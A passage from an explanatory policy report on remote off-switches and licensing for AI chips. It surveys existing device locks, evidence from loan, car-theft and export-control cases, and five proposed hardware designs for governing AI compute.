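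Many business PCs have a cheaper equivalent, Intel's Active Management Technology, which appeared in 2005 and later moved to the management engine. It works even if the PC is asleep or has crashed, but it shares the PC's network connection, so it can't communicate if the network hardware fails. Anyone at the machine who knows the password can turn it off in the firmware settings.

A server's management controller can cut its power remotely, which stops everything in the server, including any AI chips, without relying on the operating system. But someone in the data centre can turn the server back on. The feature exists so that administrators don't have to walk to the machine, and its designers had no reason to stop them from overriding it. Smugglers who divert a server also get its management controller. A government could order a law-abiding company to use the controllers to shut its servers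 down, but enforcement would then depend on the company's obedience rather than on the hardware.

The management engine can also cut the power without an instruction from anyone. Ruan describes a protection that shuts the computer down immediately if the engine detects that something else has altered its reserved memory. The hardware enforces this rule against a hostile holder without a remote authority, but the rule is fixed in advance and protects the engine itself.

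### Processor features that need a licence

Intel On Demand, introduced in 2023 with the fourth generation of Xeon Scalable processors, moves the check into a server's main processor. Some of these chips contain circuits that speed up particular jobs, such as encryption or data compression. These circuits are off when the chip is sold, and the customer can pay to turn them on later.

On some Intel processors, an administrator can unlock new features by loading a signed licence. The processor checks the signature, stores the licence in its own permanent memory and makes the features available after a restart. Reinstalling the operating system doesn't affect the licence, and the processor doesn't need to contact Intel each time it starts.

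Of the products described here, On Demand is the closest to the licensing designs for AI chips in where it puts the check. It shows that a chipmaker can sell server processors that verify a signed permission in hardware. However, a processor without the licence still does all its ordinary work. Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining was similar in that it slowed only mining on a graphics card. Customers also have little reason to try to bypass On Demand's check, since those who don't pay only go without an extra feature. They would have a much stronger motive if they stood to lose the whole processor.

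### Who decides and what enforces the decision

The table compares the products on the four questions.

| System | Where the check runs | Survives reinstalling the software? | Needs a network? | Who can undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Lock on an iPhone | Setup program, which secure boot protects | Yes | To unlock; stays locked offline | The owner, a managing organisation or Apple |
| Activation Lock on a Mac | Start-up software that runs before macOS | Yes | To unlock; stays locked offline | The owner, a managing organisation or Apple |
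| Android factory reset protection | Operating system, using a secret in protected storage | Yes | Not to lock | The owner, with a Google account or the old screen lock |
| Absolute | Agent in the operating system, which firmware reinstalls | Yes | For a stop command, but not for the timer | The customer's administrators |
| Intel Anti-Theft Technology (discontinued) | Chipset | Yes | For a stop command, but not for the timer | The owner or an administrator, with a password |
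| Samsung TV Block | Samsung's server | Unclear | To lock | Samsung |
| Remote power control | Separate controller or chipset | Yes | To receive the command | Anyone who can turn the machine back on |
| Intel On Demand | Main processor | Yes | Not once the licence is loaded | Intel, by selling a licence |

A lock can be considered hardware-enforced if it would still work after the server disappeared and the holder controlled all the ordinary software. Intel Anti-Theft Technology would still lock the laptop when its timer ran out, and On Demand would still keep unlicensed features off, so the hardware enforces the rule in both products. Surviving a reinstallation is not enough to qualify, since almost every system in the table does so.

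Apple decides through its servers which devices Activation Lock applies to, and the hardware-backed start-up process makes that decision hard to bypass, most directly on a Mac. Android's protection can take effect without a server, but the operating system does the blocking. Software also carries out Absolute's freeze and Samsung's TV Block, although Absolute's firmware makes its software much harder to remove. Remote power control uses hardware to carry out a command but doesn't enforce it afterwards.

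People do already disable whole devices from a distance, and the chipset in Intel's laptops could do it without a message from outside. But the laptop's owner chose that lock and held a password for it. On Demand serves the manufacturer's interests and runs in a server processor, but it controls only optional features. An off-switch for AI chips would have to stop a whole data-centre processor against the wishes of the company that owns it, and none of these products does that.

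## Whether disabling changes behaviour: theft, debt and diverted goods

Even a lock that nobody can bypass may change behaviour very little, since a thief can still sell a locked phone for parts. To show that remote disabling changes behaviour, researchers need to know roughly what people would have done without the lock. The best evidence comes from loans, because economists could randomly choose which borrowers got a lock. The evidence for cars and phones comes from theft records, and the evidence for diverted machinery comes only from individual cases.

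### Borrowers whose solar power switches off

Fenix International, at the time the largest seller of home solar systems in Uganda, let customers pay in instalments. A customer paid $5 to $10 upfront for a system that could run lamps and a radio and charge phones, then sent small payments by mobile phone. If a payment was late, the battery stopped supplying electricity until the next payment arrived.

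Gertler, Green and Wolfram (2021), in *Digital Collateral*, used this lock in a randomised experiment. Fenix also lent cash for school fees to customers who had finished paying for their solar systems, and it used the same lock to secure the new loan. The loan in the experiment was $81, about 6% of an average household's annual income. Borrowers paid a $13 deposit and then owed a little under $1 a day for 100 days. The researchers sent text messages to 27,081 eligible customers, and 3,300 replied that they were interested. The researchers randomly divided these customers into four groups:

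- The *locked* group could borrow on the usual terms, with the lock.
- The *unlocked* group could borrow on the same terms, but without the lock.
- The *surprise* group got the same offer as the locked group, but those who accepted it then learned that their systems would not lock.
- The *control* group got no offer.

The surprise group makes it possible to separate two effects of a lock. A lock may make a particular borrower more likely to pay, and it may also put off people who don't expect to pay, which leaves more reliable borrowers. The locked and surprise groups accepted the same offer, so a difference in their repayment comes from the lock itself. The surprise and unlocked groups both borrowed without a lock, so a difference in their repayment comes from who chose to borrow.

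| | Locked | Unlocked |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who took the loan, of those the call centre reached | 44% | 51% |
| Average share of the loan repaid after 100 days | 59% | 46% |
| Average share of the loan repaid after 150 days | 70% | 57% |
| Loans fully repaid after 200 days | 66% | 47% |
| Lender's average monthly return | −3.7% | −6.9% |

Gertler and colleagues found that 34% of borrowers with the lock had not fully repaid after 200 days, compared with 53% without it, a 19-percentage-point fall in default. About two-thirds of the improvement in repayment came from the lock itself and one-third from who chose to borrow. This split is less certain than the total, because the effect of who chose to borrow was not statistically significant on its own and the researchers could not rule out that the two effects were the same size.

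The lock probably did more than remind borrowers to pay, since Fenix sent every borrower the same text-message reminders, starting three days before each payment was due.

The researchers also compared customers by how well they had repaid their first loan. The lock itself produced virtually all of the improvement in repayment among the worse payers, while the improvement among the better payers came from differences in who chose to borrow. The worse payers are the experiment's closest match to unwilling holders, so this result supports the idea that a lock can change the behaviour of people who would rather not comply. Repayment also improved more among households that said they would pay more for an extra day of electricity, as one would expect if the lock works by withholding something people value.

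The lock raised Fenix's return by 3.2 percentage points a month, or 38 points a year. Gertler and colleagues later reported a gain of 49 points a year in the journal version of the paper. Both gains are relative to loans that did very badly. Even with the lock, Fenix lost money on average, because for the experiment it accepted riskier customers than usual and offered many of them larger loans. The school-fee loans it had made in 2018 under its normal rules earned 5.1% a month.

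The experiment included only people who had already repaid one loan to Fenix, so the lock may screen out more bad risks among new customers. Fenix put 16% of the loans on the wrong contract at first, usually for a couple of weeks. Some people in the surprise group learned that there would be no lock before they had paid the deposit, which could have affected who went ahead with the loan. Among borrowers who had paid before hearing this, the lock itself still accounted for most of the effect.

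Among households with locked loans, the lock cut off power from the median household's system for 50 of the first 200 days. Some of these households presumably had no money, so the lock couldn't make them pay, and others may have decided that they didn't need electricity that day.

The main difference from AI chips is that Fenix wanted its customers to have electricity. A borrower could get the lights back by paying a small amount, which was probably easier than anything else the borrower could try. The holder of a smuggled AI chip has no such option, because the authority doesn't want the chip to run there, whatever the holder pays. The experiment is good evidence that a lock can make people meet a condition they are able to meet, but much weaker evidence about people who can never meet it and can only give up the device or defeat the lock. The researchers measured repayment, schooling and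 household finances, but not attempts at tampering.

Lenders have found similar locks worth paying for elsewhere. Gertler and colleagues mention PayJoy, which lends against smartphones in Mexico and other countries. They also mention devices that stop a car from starting when its owner falls behind on a loan. Lenders in the United States have installed these devices in more than two million vehicles.

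### Cars that need the right key

An engine immobiliser stops a car from starting unless it detects the right key. Nobody disables the car remotely, but the immobiliser leaves a thief in a similar position, with a car they can't drive.

The European Union required immobilisers in all new cars sold from 1998. *The Engine Immobilizer* (Van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) used this rule to study car theft in the Netherlands. Because the rule applied only to new cars, whether a car had an immobiliser depended heavily on when it was made. Older and newer cars were on the same streets in the same years, facing the same police and thieves, so the study could use detailed data on individual car models to separate the immobiliser's effect from general changes in crime. Simply comparing theft before and after 1998 would have been misleading, since theft might have been falling anyway.

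Thieves who can't start a new car may steal an old one instead. If this displacement were complete, immobilisers would move thefts to older cars without reducing the total. *The Engine Immobilizer* estimates that immobilisers reduced the probability of car theft by about 50% on average between 1995 and 2008, counting both the protection for cars that had them and the extra risk for cars that didn't.

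This is the strongest evidence that locks reduce theft. It concerns a simple, cheap device and a very large number of thieves, many of whom presumably had alternatives to stealing. An average across all of them can't show whether those who gave up were opportunists or organised gangs with tools and buyers. This matters for AI chips because opportunists are not the main concern there.

### Phone thefts after Activation Lock

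Apple introduced Activation Lock in September 2013. In February 2015, officials in San Francisco, New York and London announced large falls in phone theft. The Register's *Now not even muggers want your iPhone* (2015) lists the falls by city.

| City | Change in all smartphone thefts | Change in iPhone thefts | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | −27% | −40% | January 2013 to December 2014 |
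| New York | −16% | −25% | January 2013 to December 2014 |
| London | −40% | Not given | October 2013 to October 2014 |

The New York figures cover robberies, according to *Cell phone thefts down sharply in SF, NY, London*. News reports also give different dates. Fortune's *Those 'kill switches' on smartphones are working* (2015), a Reuters report, gives the same iPhone figures but says they cover the 12 months after Apple added the lock.

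The timing and the larger fall for iPhones both fit the claim that the lock deterred thieves, but other crime was falling too. CIO's *Drop in smartphone thefts after kill-switch introduction* reports that all robberies and thefts in San Francisco fell by 22% from 2013 to 2014. iPhone thefts fell by 40%, which left them 23% below the level they would have reached by following that trend. Thefts of smartphones of all makes fell by 27%, which left them only 6% below it.

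The 6% figure is the better estimate of the lock's effect on phone theft as a whole, because it includes thieves who switched to other phones. It may be slightly too low, because the citywide total includes phone thefts, and if the lock prevented some of them, it also made the general trend look steeper.

Some thieves seem to have switched to phones that couldn't be disabled. In June 2014 Eric Schneiderman, then New York's attorney general, reported that thefts of Samsung phones had risen while thefts of Apple products had fallen. He concluded that criminals had learned to target phones without kill switches, according to WBUR's *iPhone Kill Switch Reducing Theft* (2014). In San Francisco, Samsung thefts rose by 12% and Apple thefts fell by 38%. Elmer-DeWitt (2014), in *No, phone thieves don't prefer Samsung to Apple*, pointed out that thieves still greatly preferred Apple phones. Since they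 had been stealing far fewer Samsungs, a 12% rise would have offset only a small part of the fall in Apple thefts. Some of the rise could also have come from growth in the number of Samsung phones in use, which the percentages don't adjust for.

The officials who published the police figures had campaigned to make phone companies add anti-theft features. Schneiderman and George Gascón, San Francisco's district attorney, led the campaign, and London's mayor joined them in August 2013, according to the Mayor of London's *Boris Johnson Joins International “Secure Our Smartphones” Initiative* (2013). The campaign gave the officials a reason to credit the lock rather than a general fall in crime, though that doesn't make the figures wrong.

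Activation Lock was also optional at first, so a thief in 2014 couldn't be sure that a stolen iPhone would have it. Thieves had a clearer warning with cars, because every new one had an immobiliser. The lock might therefore deter more thieves once it is standard. But thieves have also had more than a decade since 2014 to find buyers for locked phones and their parts. For both reasons, the 2014 figures are a poor basis for estimating how much the lock deters phone theft today.

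### Farm machines taken from Melitopol

In spring 2022 Russian troops reportedly took 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Some of the machines travelled about 700 miles to Chechnya, where the thieves found that someone had locked them remotely. CTV News republished CNN's original report as *Russians plunder US$5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*.

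This is probably the best-known case of remote disabling in a war, but the evidence for it is thin. CNN's source was a Ukrainian businessman in the area, whom DW describes as unnamed. Later accounts differ on important details:

- CNN reported that the thieves couldn't use any of the equipment, but Reichenberger (2022), in *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted*, wrote that only some of it was disabled.
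- Farm Equipment (2022), a trade magazine, credits the dealership, Agrotek, with locking the machines. The Drive's *John Deere Tractors Stolen by Russia in Ukraine Remotely Disabled* (2022) notes that the reports it drew on didn't identify who had done it.

If the businessman's account is right, the lock stopped the thieves from using the machines but didn't deter the theft, presumably because nobody involved had expected it. The thieves also seem to have left the machines connected. The machines' GPS equipment was still reporting their position when they reached the Chechen village of Zakhan Yurt, so a stop command could probably have reached them there too. Thieves who knew about the lock could have tried to block the signal. The case therefore shows that a stop command can work against soldiers who aren't expecting one. That isn't enough to show that one would work on smuggled AI chips,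 because anyone who smuggled chips after a law had required an off-switch would know about the switch.

### Machine tools that lock when someone moves them

Some industrial machine tools are a closer parallel, because their makers added a lock partly to enforce export controls. Computer-controlled machine tools cut metal into precise shapes for many civilian products, but also for missile and aircraft parts, so governments restrict where companies may sell them. A maker can check its first customer but has little control over resale.

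In December 2007 the Japanese company Yamazaki Mazak announced that it was fitting a relocation detector to every new machine it made, according to American Machinist's *Yamazaki initiative supports social responsibility and export compliance* (2007). If someone moves the machine, it won't restart until the owner gets a new code from Mazak. The code changes with every move, according to a fuller American Machinist article on the announcement. Marubeni Citizen had already fitted similar detectors to machines bound for Asian countries in 2001 and made them standard in April 2007, according to American Machinist's *Machine Tools as WMDs*.

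DMG MORI, a German-Japanese rival, also sends a person to unlock the machine. According to the company's *Export Control*, export control staff first register the GPS coordinates of the machine's intended location and the name of the employee who will visit. The employee then takes a GPS reading beside the machine. The machine can be activated if this reading matches the registered coordinates, but stays off if someone has moved it without permission.

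A relocation lock avoids the main weakness of a stop command, because the sensor and the lock are both inside the machine and still work if its connection is cut. Unlocking also involves a check that would be hard to carry out from another country. However, honest owners need the maker's help every time they rearrange a factory. Vernyi reports in *Mazak Makes a Stand on Export Control Compliance* that Brian Papke, the head of Mazak's US business, accepted that the company might lose some sales and that buyers might worry about resale value.

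Makers describe these locks publicly, so their existence is well documented, but it is much less clear whether they have kept machines from people who shouldn't have them. Ukrainska Pravda's *Machine tools for war* (2026) used customs data to trace at least $1.2 million worth of equipment from DMG Mori's Polish factory that reached Russia between the start of the full-scale invasion and November 30, 2024. The last of these deliveries was a machine made in 2017. DMG Mori told journalists that it had fitted the lock as standard worldwide only since January 1, 2024, and that it could not trace or control older machines without it. The 2017 machine may never have had a lock, so its arrival in Russia doesn't show that the lock failed.

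For the same investigation, a journalist posed as a buyer for a Russian military supplier and called a dealer in Turkey. The dealer said that new DMG Mori machines would be difficult but possible to get, and that it had been done before. The dealer may have said they were difficult to get because of the lock, because of sanctions or to justify a higher price.

C4ADS's *War Machine* (2024), a report from a US non-profit that investigates illicit trade, recommends that other makers adopt locks like DMG Mori's. It infers from Russia's continuing imports of used machines that many makers sell machines without them. This is plausible, but the imports would look much the same if Russian buyers had found ways to get locked machines running, because customs records list machines that cross the border whether or not they work afterwards.

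There is strong demand for the diverted machines that these locks are meant to disable. Japan's economy ministry found that more than 300 lathes made by the Japanese company Tsugami had disappeared after their sale to seven Chinese companies, and that about 30 had turned up in Russia. StateWatch's *“Lost” Machines* (2025) reports these findings, which Ukraine's sanctions envoy announced in August 2025. Russian imports of Tsugami machines rose from $2–3 million a year in 2020 and 2021 to over $60 million in 2024, and almost all of the machines were unused. StateWatch doesn't discuss whether they had relocation locks. If they did, Russian companies were spending a great deal on machines that should not have worked.

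A good test would compare how often locked and unlocked machines of the same age end up working in Russian factories. This would probably be more useful for AI chips than any other evidence on remote disabling, because the buyers are factories with their own engineers and state support.

### Chip-making machines in Taiwan

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC could disable the world's most advanced chip-making machines if China invaded Taiwan. Only ASML makes these machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, are about the size of a bus and cost more than $200 million each. TSMC uses them to make Nvidia's AI chips, among others.

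Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that the machines need regular servicing and updates, through which ASML could force a shutdown remotely, according to the Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*. ASML reportedly gave Dutch officials the same assurance after US officials raised concerns (TNW, 2024). ASML and TSMC declined to comment, according to insideHPC's *TSMC's ASML Chip Machines Can Be Remotely Shut Down* (2024). The closest thing to public confirmation came in September 2023, when Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said "Nobody can control TSMC by force" and hinted that an invader would find the machines out of order.

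Even if the report is accurate, it leaves open which of two methods ASML would use. ASML might send a stop command, which an invader could try to block by disconnecting the factory, or it might stop servicing the machines, which disconnection wouldn't prevent. Refusing service would take longer to have an effect, but it would work even if the machines contain no switch, provided ASML's expertise is very hard to replace. AI chips need far less attention from their maker once they are running, so controlling them would depend more on the off-switch itself.

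Nobody has publicly used the reported capability, so there is no behaviour to measure. The capability could discourage an invasion only if Chinese leaders believed in it and valued the factories enough for it to affect their decision. Liu's remark suggests that TSMC wanted potential invaders to believe it.

### Why a well-funded holder is different

The loan and car studies, and to a lesser extent the phone figures, support the claim that disabling makes a device less valuable to an ordinary holder, and that some people respond by paying their debts or stealing less. The holders in those studies mostly had one device at a time and little to gain from learning how the lock worked.

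A company or state with thousands of identical devices can spread the cost of defeating a lock across all of them. Suppose finding a way past a particular lock costs $10 million. Nobody would spend that to use one stolen phone, but for a company with 20,000 locked AI chips, it comes to $500 a chip if the same method works on all of them. Defeating a lock that is good enough for phones could be a minor expense for such a company, so theft statistics can't show how strong a lock on AI chips would need to be.

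A lock could still affect smuggling when the final buyer is a state, because small traders do much of the work. The Russian company that received DMG Mori's 2017 machine officially had two employees, and its website offered wooden corks. Such a trader is an ordinary holder and probably couldn't repair a locked machine, and its customers would want a lower price to cover the risk of receiving one. The lock would make diversion less profitable until the final buyer's engineers learned to defeat it, after which it would make very little difference.

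## Off-switches and operating licences proposed for AI chips

How long a lock on an AI chip would stop a well-funded buyer from bypassing it depends on what the lock checks and where engineers put it. Since January 2024, researchers have published at least five designs for such locks. All of them build on security features that leading AI chips already have, and add a requirement, absent from today's chips, that the chip have someone's permission to keep working.

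### What AI chips already contain

Several of the designs use Nvidia's H100 as their example. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, quotes an Nvidia product brief which says that when the H100 starts up, a separate security device checks that the firmware is genuine before it lets the GPU run. The H100 also has *rollback protection*, which prevents anyone from loading an older version of the firmware that is genuine but may contain a flaw Nvidia has since fixed. The chip stores the number of the oldest version it will accept, and that number can go up but never down.

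Nvidia also fuses cryptographic keys into each H100 at the factory. The chip can use them to sign reports about itself, which software in a protected part of the server's main processor verifies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* takes this description from a 2024 report by RAND, a US research organisation. According to RAND, Nvidia designed these features for cloud services, where several customers share the same hardware and want to keep their data private. The features don't protect the GPU's own operation from physical attack.

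A licence for a set amount of work also needs a way to measure that work. The H100 already measures its arithmetic operations, its memory accesses, the data it exchanges with other chips and the power it uses. However, Nvidia built these counters to find faults, and ordinary firmware can access them, so they would need protection before anyone could rely on them to stop a licence holder from cheating.

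An H100 can therefore refuse unsigned firmware, prove its identity and measure its own activity, but Nvidia denies that anyone can switch it off remotely. In August 2025, after a Chinese regulator had summoned the company over alleged security risks in its chips, its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (MLex, *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors*, 2025). Nvidia had a strong commercial reason to say this, since it wanted Chinese customers to trust its products, but the researchers who want off-switches also describe them as something chipmakers would have to add.

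### A security module that can block the chip

CNAS proposed the earliest of the designs in January 2024. Every high-performance data-centre AI chip would contain a hardened *security module*, which would check that the chip's firmware and software were valid and up to date. The module would also check the operating licence of any chip that needed one. A chip that failed any check would not operate at all. The manufacturer or a regulator would issue the licences and renew them periodically.

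The firmware check would be useful even for chips that needed no licence. If someone found a flaw in the firmware, owners would have to install the corrected version to keep their chips running, even if they wanted to exploit the flaw.

CNAS judged that existing chips had some of the necessary parts and that companies could fill most of the gaps with moderate effort. Protecting the module from physical tampering would be much harder, so CNAS suggested introducing the system in stages. Chipmakers could first send firmware updates with a simple licence check to chips bound for places with a high risk of diversion. They could then make the hardware *tamper-evident*, so that any tampering would leave a permanent trace for inspectors to find. Later chips could be *tamper-proof*, so that tampering would fail. Governments would also need to track who owned the chips and, in some cases, inspect them.

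The proposal outlined what the module should do but did not include a circuit design. It also did not specify how the chip would measure its use or what a licence would contain.

### Licences that run out with use

RAND's 2024 report answered some of these questions with a scheme called *offline licensing*, in which each licence permits a set amount of work. O'Gara and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the RAND report, write that besides the licence, the chip needs a meter that measures its work and a circuit that slows or stops it.

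The meter could count things such as running time, electricity use, arithmetic operations and data sent to memory or to other chips. Counting several of these would make cheating harder, because the chip could compare the readings and detect any that were inconsistent. It would also let a regulator limit the activities that matter most for AI, though a design meant only to turn the whole chip on or off doesn't need this detail.

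*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a RAND scheme in which a chip with an expired licence falls to 1% of its normal performance. Once their licences expired, 20,000 smuggled chips would do about as much work as 200 licensed ones, which would hurt the smuggler nearly as much as a complete shutdown. An honest owner whose renewal was late would still have a machine that responded, though it could not do much useful AI work.

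The chip would need protected meters, a slowing mechanism that the holder couldn't bypass, and storage where nobody could replace the licence issuer's public key. O'Gara and colleagues leave the choice of issuer to policymakers.

RAND pointed to Intel On Demand as a similar product already on sale, but it is a less encouraging commercial precedent now than it was in 2024. Intel archived the project's public code in November 2025, and Tom's Hardware, in *Intel quietly kills controversial software defined silicon initiative*, doubts that the product was ever widely adopted. Server customers had objected to paying extra for circuits already inside the processors they had bought. Buyers who disliked paying to unlock an optional feature would presumably object more to needing permission to use the whole processor.

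### A switch delivered as a firmware update

Petrie's design from April 2024 was an attempt to get offline licensing working quickly, without waiting for new hardware. It would run in the chip's firmware and measure use in *clock cycles*, the regular ticks that pace a processor's work. The chip would go through the following steps:

1. Secure boot checks that the firmware is genuine.
2. The firmware looks in the chip's memory for a licence that it has not used before.
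3. It checks that the licence names this particular chip, has a higher number than any earlier licence, grants a sensible allowance and carries the regulator's signature.
4. It records the licence number and adds the allowance to a meter, after which the owner can use the chip normally.
5. The meter counts down with each clock cycle. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

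Without a valid licence, the chip would do no computation and only display a request for one. Each licence would name a particular chip, so an owner could not use a single licence on thousands of chips. It would also have a number, so the owner could not use the licence again on the same chip.

Petrie gives the example of a licence for 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under seven days. Switching the chip off would waste any unused cycles, because a simple version of the design has no secure place to store how many remain.

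The regulator signs the licences, and the chip checks the signature using a public key in its firmware. The manufacturer signs the firmware, so the chip's holder can't substitute a different public key. Petrie would not let manufacturers decide who gets a licence, since they might be reluctant to refuse their own customers. They could, however, deliver the licences through their existing servers. Manufacturers would still have a great deal of power, because anyone with the manufacturer's signing key could produce firmware that the chip would accept as genuine but that had no licence check.

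A shortage of secure memory may also limit how often licences can expire. The safest way to record a used licence is to make a permanent change to the chip, and Petrie guesses that an existing chip may have room for only tens or hundreds of these changes. If each licence needed one change and there was room for 100, a chip meant to last five years could use a new licence only about every 18 days. Daily licences would need more than 1,800 changes. A chip without enough memory could instead send the regulator a fresh random number each time it needed permission, but this would make the system more complicated.

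Petrie estimated that a firmware-only demonstration would take about three months to develop and a sturdier version about six. Companies could have it running on new and existing chips within a year. The firmware would probably be simpler to develop than Nvidia's 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining, because it wouldn't have to distinguish one kind of workload from another. But Petrie was an outsider and acknowledged that important details of the chips were not public. No prototype has been published since then, but this doesn't show that the estimate was wrong, because only a chipmaker could build one for its own chips and Nvidia opposes the idea.

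### Thousands of small locks

The firmware design's security depends entirely on a few components, such as the program that checks the licence. Someone who defeated the check once could use the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the check over thousands of tiny circuits, called *security blocks*, to remove this weakness.

Each block controls a small but essential part of the chip's work. For example, it might do some of the addition or steer data left or right. Each block has its own random-number generator, meter and circuit for checking signatures. When the chip is turned on, every meter is at zero, so no block works. Each block then sends the authority its own random number, probably through the chip's owner, and waits for a signed licence that matches that number.

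If some of the blocks stop, the chip produces wrong answers even though most of its circuits still work. The holder would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the parts they control. Petrie argues that this reverses the usual situation in computer security, where defenders have to stop every attack and an attacker needs to succeed only once.

The blocks would take up little space. Petrie estimates about 40,000 transistors for each one, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers 40,000 transistors a tight budget, because smart cards and payment terminals have needed a good deal of extra circuitry to resist physical attack. This criticism of the estimate is fair, but it probably doesn't rule out the idea. If each block were ten times as large, 10,000 of them would take up about 5% of the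 chip, and a designer could return to 0.5% by using 1,000.

The public key that identifies the authority would be part of each block's wiring. The chip would hold no secret that someone could extract and use to forge licences, but nobody could change the key after manufacture. A thief who stole the matching private key could issue unlimited licences for every chip that relied on it. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage, and requiring several independent parties to sign. Petrie doesn't settle who those parties should be, but mentions national regulators and countries that have joined an international agreement.

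Petrie also suggests mixing several kinds of block on the same chip. Some would use different forms of cryptography, in case mathematicians or quantum computers broke one of them. Others would use no cryptography and would instead compare a licence with a long list of secret values that the manufacturer had stored in the block and shared with the authority. This mix would make it less likely that a single discovery could unlock the whole chip, but each kind of block would need its own design and testing.

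The chips would also have to send out data, which is a less obvious difficulty. Petrie puts the amount at roughly 10 kilobytes for each authorisation. Each block's random number takes up 16 bytes, so a chip with 1,000 blocks would send about 16 kilobytes, and one with 10,000 blocks about 160. This is tiny for a single chip, but even at 10 kilobytes each, a cluster of 100,000 chips would send out a gigabyte every time it renewed its licences. Some data centres have no outside connection because their owners want to keep secrets in, and those owners would have trouble telling whether a gigabyte of apparently random numbers contained anything else.

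Unlike the firmware design, this one has to be part of the chip from the start. Engineers would need to fit the blocks among the chip's other circuits without slowing the chip down. A fault in the blocks could also disable chips whose owners had valid licences, though Petrie expects ordinary chip testing to control that risk. The project would also need substantial help from companies such as Nvidia.

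### A processor that enforces many rules

FlexHEGs are a more general approach, in which an operating licence is only one of many rules a chip could follow. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed them in *Interim Report* (August 2024), building on an idea by co-author David Dalrymple. In the fuller 2025 version, the second processor inside the sealed enclosure is called the *guarantee processor*. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through it, so it can block anything that breaks the current rules.

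One rule might require a valid licence for any use of the chip, which would make the system a remote off-switch. Others might require a licence only for very large training runs, or require the chip to show that it is in an approved country. Petrie and colleagues also allow for a version with no enforcement, in which the processor only produces evidence about how the owner has used the chip. The signers of the rules could range from the owner alone to a majority of a group of governments.

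The enclosure has a separate alarm system. If it detects tampering, it erases the secrets on both chips, including the key they use to sign reports. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses. The alarm works independently of the guarantee processor so that nobody can set it off remotely, which means the design's most destructive response cannot serve as a remote off-switch.

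Controls in one place are easier to protect than thousands of blocks spread across a chip, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that they also create a single point of failure. The guarantee processor could also slow down the AI chip if all traffic has to pass through it, and nobody has published measurements of how much.

The processor could start from existing open designs for security chips, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, but the enclosure, alarm system and software for checking the rules would be largely new. Petrie and colleagues expect that reaching a very high standard of physical security will take several years. As a stopgap, they suggest letting a modified network card supervise a whole server, protected by locks, seals and cameras. That might be enough if the data centre's owner agreed to inspections, but not if the owner had bought smuggled chips.

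The table compares the five designs.

| Design | What it checks | What stops | Who signs | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security module (2024) | Firmware, software and, where required, a licence | The whole chip | Manufacturer or regulator | A hardened module and protection against tampering |
| Offline licensing (2024) | A licence for a set amount of work | The chip falls to 1% of its performance | Undecided | Protected meters and a way to slow the chip |
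| Firmware licence (2024) | A licence for a set number of clock cycles | The whole chip | Regulator, with the manufacturer signing the firmware | Firmware only, if the chip has enough secure memory |
| Embedded security blocks (2025) | A separate licence for each block | Essential parts throughout the chip | Undecided; regulators or several countries | Thousands of circuits in every new chip |
| FlexHEG (2024–2025) | Any rule the processor can test, including a licence | Whatever the rule forbids, up to the whole chip | The owner, a government or a group of governments | A second processor, a sealed enclosure and new software |

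### How close the designs are to working hardware

As far as the published literature shows, none of the five designs had been built by April 2026. Some of their components were on sale, but nobody had published a test of an AI chip that stopped working because its licence had expired.

The most systematic assessment is *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published that month. It rates 20 methods of controlling AI hardware on a four-level scale. *Currently deployable* means that a working prototype or product exists. *Near-term* means that the method needs more engineering but no fundamental research. *Requires R&D* means that the method is technically plausible but has no working prototype, and *speculative* means that there is no clear way to build it.

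Off-switches built into the hardware get the third rating, "requires R&D", mainly because new hardware takes years to design and manufacture and years more to replace what people already own. Slowing or disabling chips remotely gets the same rating on technical grounds but is "speculative" politically, because many countries would object to another government having that power. A licence system built on the security features that companies already sell is "near-term", but the rating drops to "requires R&D" if the system has to resist a government with physical access to the chips.

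These ratings come from a review of published work, not from experiments. Where sources disagreed, the review took the more cautious view. It cites one group of researchers who call such remote enforcement "highly speculative" and another who rated the readiness of on-chip controls as low because no working prototypes exist. CNAS was more optimistic, saying that moderate effort could close most of the gaps. Part of the disagreement seems to be about whom the lock has to stop. A licence check for honest companies, which would never try to bypass it, is a modest engineering project, but it may be impossible to build one that a hostile government couldn't bypass.

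Specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy reached a similar position at a workshop in August 2024. In a report based on the discussions, O'Gara and colleagues describe research on licensing for AI chips as being at an early stage and list basic questions that nobody has answered. For example, researchers don't know how well existing secure boot would protect a licence system from an owner who wanted to defeat it, or how to check licences reliably across hundreds of thousands of chips. A workshop can't prove that a design would work or fail. Engineers would normally settle these questions by building a prototype and attacking it.

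CNAS recommended that the US government offer a public prize to anyone who found weaknesses in the security features of today's AI chips, and let companies export chips to riskier places only as the protections were shown to work. The prize results would be much better evidence than expert ratings, because they would show how long the security of real hardware held up against people trying to break it.

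### A holder with the chip and a large budget

The most serious engineering objection is that a determined holder can work on the chip in its own building for as long as it likes. Most computer security features protect an owner from outsiders, but here, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, the owner may be the attacker. A government or large company could afford a specialist laboratory and plenty of spare chips to practise on. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in a similar technology, the protected areas of Intel's ordinary processors, which were supposed to keep data safe even from the machine's owner.

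Supporters reply that a lock doesn't have to be unbreakable if breaking it is expensive enough. A holder can spread the cost of finding a shared flaw over thousands of chips, but has to pay for physical alterations chip by chip. If altering each chip cost $5,000 in skilled work and ruined parts, unlocking 20,000 chips would cost $100 million.

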